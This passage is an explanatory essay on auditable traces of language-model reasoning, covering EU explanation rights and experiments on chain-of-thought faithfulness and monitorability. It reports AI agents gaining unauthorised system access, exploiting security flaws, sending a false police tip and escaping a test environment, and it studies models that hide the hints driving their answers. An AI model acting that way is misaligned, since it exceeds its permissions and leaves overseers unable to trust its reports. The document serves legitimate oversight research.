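# Auditable traces of how a language model reaches a statement, and what formal proof can and cannot supply

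## What a trace is asked to show, and who asks for it

An auditable trace is a step-by-step record that accompanies a statement and that someone other than its producer can check. Tax inspectors and mathematics examiners have long demanded such records from people, and many users, regulators and researchers now demand them from language models. The record may describe how the model arrived at the statement or explain why the statement is true. Much of the confusion about what models can supply comes from treating these as the same thing.

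A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It takes all the text so far, including the instructions, the user's question and its own output, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small routine picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process, which takes a hundred or so rounds for a paragraph. The constants in the arithmetic, called parameters or weights, run into the billions. Training set them automatically by adjusting them over a vast amount of text to make the correct next token more probable. An engineer therefore has no list of rules to consult for the one behind an answer.

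A chain of thought is text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The model generates this text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can use a partial result it has already written when generating later tokens. However, it is not guaranteed to use that result in the way a reader would suppose.

### Four things the demand can mean

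Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number, and the model answers "no". "Show how you got there" could be a request for any of these:

1. A full log of the computation, meaning every number that the program multiplied or added on the way to the word "no".
2. A written account, such as "2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91, but 7 does, 13 times". A chain of thought is a written account, and so is an explanation that the model produces afterwards on request.
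3. A causal account of the internal mechanism: which parts of all that arithmetic made the difference. Perhaps something inside the model amounts to trial division. Perhaps it is closer to recall, since 91 is a stock example of a number that looks prime and isn't.
4. A checkable justification: 7 × 13 = 91.

The justification is by far the shortest, and it settles whether 91 is prime, but it contains no information about the model. It would be just as valid coming from a pocket calculator or a stranger. Machine-checked mathematics supplies justifications of this kind, sometimes at enormous length. A perfect causal account would instead establish why this program printed "no", and the reason could be a terrible one.

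One reason to want more than a justification is that most statements do not have one. For example, no multiplication settles whether an applicant will pay a phone bill. *Correct but Incomplete*, by Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, gives another reason through a comparison with school examinations. An examiner can judge a pupil's general competence from a few worked problems, so long as the pupil actually carried out the written steps. The line 7 × 13 = 91 gives no reason to trust the same model about 8,633 (which is 89 × 97), but a true account of its method might.

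### The full log

A model produces its answer entirely by arithmetic on stored numbers, so an engineer who keeps the weights, the input, the software and the random draws can rerun the calculation and record every intermediate value. The rerun may not match exactly, because computers round as they go and the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of the sum. Occasionally, that changes which token scores highest. Recording the order of the additions, or the values themselves, solves this problem. For most commercial models, only the developer could do any of this, because only the developer has the weights.

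By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A model with eight billion parameters, which is small by present standards, therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token. A person checking one operation per second, nonstop, would need about five hundred years to check a single-token answer such as "no".

A second computer could check the whole log quickly, so length is the lesser problem. The larger one is that the check would confirm only that the first computer multiplied and added correctly, which it would also have done on the way to "yes, 91 is prime". No line of the log is a step about prime numbers, so a mistake about prime numbers cannot appear as a wrong line.

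The log can still establish that a particular model produced a disputed output from a particular input, which matters if somebody alleges tampering. Researchers also use it to try to build causal accounts. But because the log starts after training ends, it contains the model's weights but not the reasons they have the values they do.

### Faithful, plausible, complete, valid

A trace is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is complete if it leaves out no important influence on the output. It is valid if every step follows from the premises and earlier steps, whatever process produced it.

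In the 91 example, the user might add, "My answer sheet has it as not prime." The model writes that 2, 3 and 5 fail, that 7 works, and that 91 is therefore not prime. This trace is valid and plausible. But if the model would have answered "prime" without the remark, the trace is incomplete, because it omits what decided the answer. Whether it is also unfaithful depends on what happened inside the model, and the same text could have been produced in two ways. The remark may have fixed the answer without any contribution from the division, which would make the trace unfaithful. Or it may have prompted a more thorough search for a divisor, in which case the division did contribute and the trace is accurate in what it includes.

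A trace can also be faithful without being valid or convincing. In the trace "91 ends in 1, so it is not prime", the conclusion does not follow, since 11 also ends in 1 and is prime, and few readers would accept the step. But the trace is faithful if some crude association with final digits produced the answer. Adding the premise that no number ending in 1 is prime would make the argument valid even though the premise is false, because validity concerns only whether the steps follow.

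Richards and colleagues produced traces much like the answer-sheet case in six small open models by slipping the right answer into the question as the user's guess. They call such traces "correct-but-incomplete". They claim only that these traces exist, and they think no current method can measure how often they occur when nobody has planted anything. They also conclude that chains of thought are "structurally post-hoc", which is more than their evidence supports. An unmentioned hint shows that the trace omits something, but it doesn't show whether the written steps helped produce the answer.

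### A refused phone contract

European judges have had to decide which of these things a person can insist on. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weighting, and withheld the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that decision, saying the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing further, so CK went back to court.

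The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK should receive: the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her verify this information, the expert added a list of scores calculated under the same rule for the six months before and after hers. This is close to asking for the full log of the calculation, which was small enough for its log to be readable.

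The court wanted verification because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If the Vienna court had its facts right, the company had given her an unfaithful trace.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy that right. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. It suggested, as one acceptable approach, telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to apply the ruling because, according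 to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself.

"Actually applied" means that the account must be faithful. Conciseness conflicts with completeness, because a short account of a long process must leave things out. The Court could ask for both because it had a specific purpose, helping people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. They cannot do so without understanding the reasons. A log is nearly useless for that, but it helps a great deal to learn that, for example, a different address would have changed the result.

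Another merit of that last sort of explanation is that someone with access to the system can test it without understanding how the system works inside, by changing the input, running the system again and looking at the result. This method suits a scoring formula with a handful of factors but is less suited to a language model, whose input is free text that can be varied endlessly. A change of wording that looks trivial may shift the model's answer for reasons unconnected with the applicant.

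The ruling gives CK less help in finding out whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can determine its accuracy. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered by describing the explanation a company owes, and did not adopt the expert's list. It did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain the gap between the favourable result the company had reported and the actual profiling. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's blanket exclusion for trade secrets is incompatible with this requirement. An authority may therefore see more than the applicant does, but the judges gave it the material to balance the competing interests, and using it to audit the explanation would go beyond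 that purpose.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, which the AI Act Service Desk publishes, a person can require the organisation using an AI system to provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rest on the output of a "high-risk" system from the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses (the article excludes critical infrastructure). The law firm Cobalt says the list includes recruitment and creditworthiness assessment.

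The GDPR provision that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that an official or a manager makes based on a system's output. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so someone in CK's position would still use the GDPR.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, argues that the Court's standard should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants explanations that let consumers detect errors, discrimination and breaches of the Act itself, such as poor validation or missing human oversight. But even a perfectly faithful account of how a system produced one score may not show whether anybody validated the system. A complainant needs the system's documentation to find that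 out.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The Act, including Article 86, became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. About a week earlier, the EU had published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* agree on the dates. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments neither change nor delay it. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 therefore probably applies formally now but has little practical effect until December 2027. No authority appears to have settled the point.

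Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

### Agents and the people who answer for them

CK wanted grounds for disputing a decision already made. People responsible for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, want to know what an agent is doing while they can still stop it. Afterwards, they want to establish who should be held accountable for what it did.

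In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that "Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability", as the subtitle puts it. They open with several incidents. OpenAI's internal agents pursued a scheme over several days to gain unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents at Anthropic exploited security flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers, and sent a false tip to a real police force. Google's Gemini model escaped a test environment run by another firm and hacked several companies.

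Investigators of such an incident may have a record of actions, which CK lacked, showing commands sent, files opened and messages posted. Richards and colleagues call such records constructive traces and favour them because each step in them took place. They treat that as a lower bound on faithfulness, which seems right, but the bound is low. The same command can come from misreading an instruction or from a plan to get round a safeguard, and the list of commands may look identical in both cases.

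*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI and Redwood Research among others, recommends that developers monitor chains of thought for the intent to misbehave, though it concedes that some misbehaviour will go undetected. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that can read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that the leading models it covers are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

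The advantage may not last. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the chain of thought in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) as a way past the "black box" and warns that technical and commercial pressures could take it away. Some of the pressure comes from safety work. Process supervision, in which developers reward a model for good individual steps, may make the model safer, but it can involve training the chain of thought directly. A model trained this way may learn to write steps that graders like, which would make the text weaker evidence of anything else. The Forum leaves open whether the gain in safety would justify that loss of evidence.

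Monitoring requires a less complete trace than auditing does. A chain of thought that omits half of what influenced the answer can still be enough for a monitor, if a harmful plan would appear in the other half. Experimenters can test part of this directly by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

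## Planted hints: influences that the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers rarely know in advance what influenced a language model's answer, so they plant an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The result is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint. Most papers call this share a faithfulness rate, but "disclosure rate" is a safer name because it measures disclosure.

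Suppose researchers put 100 questions with four options each to a model, always hinting at a wrong answer that the model had not given the first time. The numbers here are made up:

| Answer after the hint | Questions | Chains of thought that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 60 | – |
| Changed to the hinted option | 30 | 9 |
| Changed to another option | 10 | – |

The disclosure rate is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. The 60 unchanged answers drop out because nobody can tell whether the hint affected them.

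Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some of the 30 answers that moved to the hinted option would have done so without the hint. The ten answers that changed to other options help estimate how many. Each question has two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so about five answers moved to each, and perhaps five of the 30 reached the hinted option by chance too. If none of those five chains mentions the hint, the rate among the other 25 is 9 ÷ 25, or 36%.

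Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning the hint. A chain of thought might include "the professor favours C, but let me check" and then work out the answer independently. A search for the word "professor" would count that as disclosure, but a stricter reader would want the chain to show that the answer depended on the hint. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model, called a judge.

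The method goes back to Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. For one hint, they placed solved examples before the question and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one always came in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and that the bias cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers, giving reasons other than the pattern.

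### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. One of the hints meant to be more worrying stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it. When the models used this kind of hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

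The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The chains also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

The researchers then tested whether training would increase disclosure. They rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct final answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also disclose more in it. Disclosure at first rose by 63% of its starting level on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and by 41% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

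The figure was much lower in another experiment, in which researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the hint decided nearly every answer. In an example from Anthropic, the model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model argues for fish at length without mentioning the hint.

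Exam questions with hints attached are an unusual situation for a model. These questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers acknowledge that a harder task might force a model to write out its real reasoning.

### The same test on open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are published for others to run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main count. The other five moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought disclosed the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

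Model size explained little of this spread. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think each have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Young attributes the spread to training methods, which is plausible, but the twelve models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, with a rate of 39% in Chen's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the hosted model may have changed between the studies, that the judge applied a broader definition, and that the new hints were more explicit. Chen's unauthorised-access hint let the model choose whether to use the information, while Young's version told the model to use it. A chain of thought is more likely to mention information the model was told to use.

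The choice of judge had a large effect too. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to check whether the answer depended on the hint. Young also ran a two-stage procedure that accepted any chain containing a suitable keyword and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. Both columns below describe the same chains of thought:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
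|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain that followed the professor referred to the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. Overall, the two-stage procedure gave 82.6%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) added a search for keywords alone, which gave 74.4%. The models' relative rankings depend on the method, although Young says they stay stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve under Claude Sonnet 4's classifications and first under the two-stage procedure.

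A customer who receives only the final answer would miss most disclosures of the hint. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since a reply to a multiple-choice question needs little more than a letter.

### Preferences found in a user's files

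An AI assistant may read the user's emails, notes and browsing history, and any of these can shift its answer without anyone planting a hint in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models, including several large ones from 2026, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives material that reveals the user's politics. This material is either a plain summary of the user's views or a raw artefact, such as a set of emails, from which the model must infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result.

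Among answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, a stricter test than looking for a mention. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the material came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Failure to understand the material is an unlikely explanation, because each of the 11 models given a separate comprehension test identified the right side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

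The absolute rates are less reliable than these comparisons because, with only two sides to choose from, some answers will have matched the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model had taken no firm side without the material. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main pattern. The pattern is unwelcome for auditors because a preference buried in retrieved documents is harder to spot from outside than one in the user's question.

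### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint experiments and other evidence that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, meaning a reliable understanding of why a model produced its output. The hint experiments bear mainly on sufficiency. If a chain of thought can read well and still omit what changed the answer, having one is not enough. Chains of thought are also unnecessary if another method, such as intervening on a model's internal activity, could supply the same understanding. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and do not want developers to abandon them. They object to researchers treating them as explanations without further checks, which they estimate happened in 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought.

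Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They illustrate this with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. A model would normally add these to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. That chain is unsound as well as incomplete. But because the definition requires all three conditions, even a chain in which every line is accurate counts as unfaithful if it leaves out one important cause. They soften this a little by not requiring the text to match the internal computation one to one.

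In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. A model computes in many places at once, so any readable account of that computation must compress it and leave things out. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

They first reproduced the usual result on three models with three to eight billion parameters. In every combination of model, question set and hint, the written reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. They then ran other tests on the chains flagged for this omission, altering the written reasoning or making the model unlearn a step. For some models, more than half of the flagged chains passed.

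Zaman and Srivastava also separated the influence that passes through the chain of thought from the influence that bypasses it. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10% when it sees the original question followed by its original chain of thought. The experimenters leave the question unchanged but replace the chain with one that the model wrote after seeing the professor hint and that never mentions the professor. If the probability of C rises to 40%, the indirect effect, which passes through the chain, is 30 percentage points. They also test the original chain with the hint added to the question. If the probability rises from 10% to 35%, the direct effect, which bypasses the chain, is 25 percentage points.

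With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three question sets. With an answer hidden in tags, the direct effect was generally larger. So at least some chains that omit the hint help produce the answer, which is evidence against the view that such text is only a justification written afterward.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests why a model might use a hint and not mention it. Statements in a chain of thought generally help the model reach its answer, and the post argues that mentioning the hint may not. On this view, the hint nudges the reasoning along the way, much as people can be swayed by something they don't notice. This would fit the mediation results, but it would not make the text accurate. If a model writes a slanted case for C because a professor favoured C, the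 text affects the model's answer but misleads readers about why the case is slanted.

### One mention in sixteen attempts

If the hint goes unmentioned only because the account is selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, then further attempts should sometimes include it. They therefore sampled 128 responses to each hinted question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. Call the number of these responses *n*, and let *c* be the number whose chain of thought mentions the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* responses drawn from the *n* mentions it:

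faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* responses omit the hint, and the researchers average the result over questions. If two of ten switched responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 20%. For four draws, the fraction is 70 ÷ 210, so faithful@4 is about 67%. For eight draws, it is 1 ÷ 45, so faithful@8 is about 98%, even though eight of the ten responses omit the hint.

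With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference when the answer was in tags or marked by black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curves as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete, arguing that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint.

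This argument is weak because the measure cannot fall as *k* grows, and it rises whenever some responses mention the hint and some do not. If each response had a fixed 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of sixteen responses would do so about 89% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, the figure would be under 2%, which would look flat on a graph. Different base rates can therefore produce both the rising and the flat curves. The paper's abstract also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment allowed more responses, not longer ones. In Chen's study, the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

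The judge's errors add further doubt. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava reran their other tests on chains that contained no hint words and got the same results, but they describe no such check for faithful@k. That measure is especially vulnerable to false reports because a single one among sixteen responses counts as success.

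An omission alone does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, and that point holds without this measure. But most of the original finding still holds for an auditor who needs a complete account of what affected the decision, because in both the older and the newer studies, a large share of the chains leave out something that did. No single percentage is reliable, though, because the rates vary so much with the wording of the hint and the choice of judge.

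Resampling could still be useful as an easy way to look for possible influences. If one rerun in sixteen mentions the applicant's postcode, the auditor knows to investigate the postcode. However, the disputed decision came from a single run, and a mention in another run is only indirect evidence about that decision.

### Clues that need working out

Most of the hints so far give the answer directly, so the model has nothing to work out in writing. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happens when the model has to decipher the clue. The study used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a clue available, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were simple, but others required work,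 such as a note in a software log that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin.

The models often didn't mention that they were using a clue, even a complex one. But when a clue was too hard to decipher without a chain of thought, they nearly always wrote out the steps of deciphering it. Among 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use clues reliably, and this prompt may also have made them more open about using them.

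METR calls this standard relaxed faithfulness. One of its invented examples passes even though the chain of thought attributes the clue to a dream, because the text includes all the arithmetic that follows. A monitor could use that text to look for a complicated plan, but an auditor trying to establish where a number came from would be badly misled.

The remaining omissions are therefore most likely for influences that require no step-by-step reasoning, and these can be the most important influences in decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for unplanted influences of this kind. A language model proposes concepts that might matter, the program varies the inputs by those concepts, and statistical tests identify the ones that shift decisions without appearing in the chains of thought. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search found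 effects of gender, race, Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing. Earlier researchers had identified the gender and race effects in hiring by hand.

The search can find only influences that the language model proposes, so it does not supply the overall rate that Richards and colleagues thought could not be obtained. But once someone suspects a particular influence, such as an applicant's name, they can test it without relying on the chain of thought, by varying it across many applications and comparing the decisions.

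## Altered steps: whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Planting a hint reveals what a chain of thought leaves out, but less about whether the steps it includes led to the answer or merely accompany it. To test this, researchers keep the question the same and edit the chain of thought. They cut it short, insert a mistake, reword it or replace it with filler, and then ask for the answer again. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the text at least to some extent.

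### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The chains were short by present standards, averaging about four sentences.

One of the algebra questions describes an imaginary people, 30% of whom own at least one TV, and says that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population has at least four TVs. The experimenters then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The question still contained the right figure, so the model was evidently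 following its own altered text.

In the truncation test, the experimenters cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for an answer each time. They plotted how often this matched the original answer and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer was the same wherever they cut. A larger area means that more of the text was needed to settle it. They calculated a similar area for inserted mistakes. These are five of the eight results:

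| Questions | Area, text cut | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

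The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions and less than 10% of the time on the easiest science questions. How often it changed the answer was not closely related to how much it improved accuracy. On the logic questions it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

If cutting part of the text leaves the answer unchanged, the model did not need that part to reach the answer. The part may still be an accurate description, because the model could have done the same calculation internally before writing it out. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and also that text which does affect the answer can be unfaithful. For example, the hint experiments showed that a professor's hint can influence the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them.

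The result of inserting a mistake is harder to interpret when the answer stays the same. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the mistake and corrected for it later in the chain. Some of the edits may also have failed to produce a plausible mistake. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of them succeeded.

The other two manipulations test more specific suspicions. Every extra token gives a model more computation, so a chain of thought might help even if its content were irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not rise. That counts against the suspicion for this model, but a model trained differently might use the extra computation. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the chains, in case the choice of words carried information that a human reader would miss. Performance stayed similar, which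 suggests that the chains helped through their ordinary meaning. This test cannot show whether an argument is slanted, because a slanted argument would survive rewording as well as an honest one.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning in most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examined the measure behind this result, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. By this measure, faithfulness rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. But if a weak model favours option A whatever the question, it will give the same answer both times, and its answer will appear not to depend on its reasoning. After a correction for such preferences, the weaker models' unfaithfulness scores fell from high to low. The paper suggests that larger models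 may already have the knowledge written out in the chain stored in their weights. If so, the measure partly reflects how easy the questions are for a given model.

### Corruption tests on eleven newer models

In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Testing each model on 30 problems with four types of corruption gave 1,320 trials. In each trial the model had to give two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one that it worked out from scratch.

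The overall faithfulness rate was 56.1%. The newest large models scored 67–69%, older ones 50–59% and the smallest 35–42%. Saffarini told the models to follow the text, and more capable models are usually better at following instructions, so these results don't necessarily contradict Lanham's apparently opposite finding. An auditor wants to know whether the model relied on its text without being told to.

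Saffarini also tested whether the models could tell that a corrupted chain contained an error. They did so in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one, which is surprisingly low for models that can solve hard mathematics problems. When the chains followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the task had become one of matching strings of text. Saffarini warns that this effect could mislead future audits. The strong influence of format is also a reason not to treat the low figures as a general measure of how well models spot mistakes.

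### Patching the model's internal values

Editing the text does not show where in the model it affects the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, changed the model's internal values instead. They ran a model on the same question with and without a chain of thought. They then copied values from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, at the positions of the chain-of-thought tokens. If the answer depends on the values at those positions, replacing them should lower the answer's probability.

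Almost any interference of this sort can disturb a model, so the researchers also patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain of thought. Let Δcot be the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability after the first patch, and Δctrl the fall after the control patch, with any rise counted as zero. Their mediation index for a layer is:

CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) ÷ (Δcot + Δctrl)

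Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If the control patch causes as large a fall as the other patch, the index is 0. The index is also set to 0 when both falls are tiny, and the denominator has a minimum value so that noise cannot inflate the ratio.

On general-knowledge questions that need several steps, the index, averaged over all layers, was highest for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, at 0.123, and was zero for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained for reasoning, scored 0.082, while the ordinary phi-4, nearly four times its size, scored 0.0065. On school arithmetic, the index tended to be higher for problems that needed longer calculations.

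The low averages do not mean that most of these models ignored their reasoning. In many of them the effect was concentrated in a few layers, and averaging over 30 or 40 layers makes such an effect look small. A model's early layers can also move useful information from the chain of thought to other positions. Patching the original positions in a later layer would then do nothing, even though the text had already influenced the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this. A low index is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it cannot establish by itself that the model bypassed the text. The heat maps they show cover only 20 questions per model.

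### Answers that researchers can read before the text gives them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early in a chain of thought the final answer is already settled. They compared three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicted the final answer from the model's internal values up to that point.
- The researchers stopped the model partway and made it answer at once, much as Lanham and colleagues had done.
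- A second language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and said which answer it had reached, if any.

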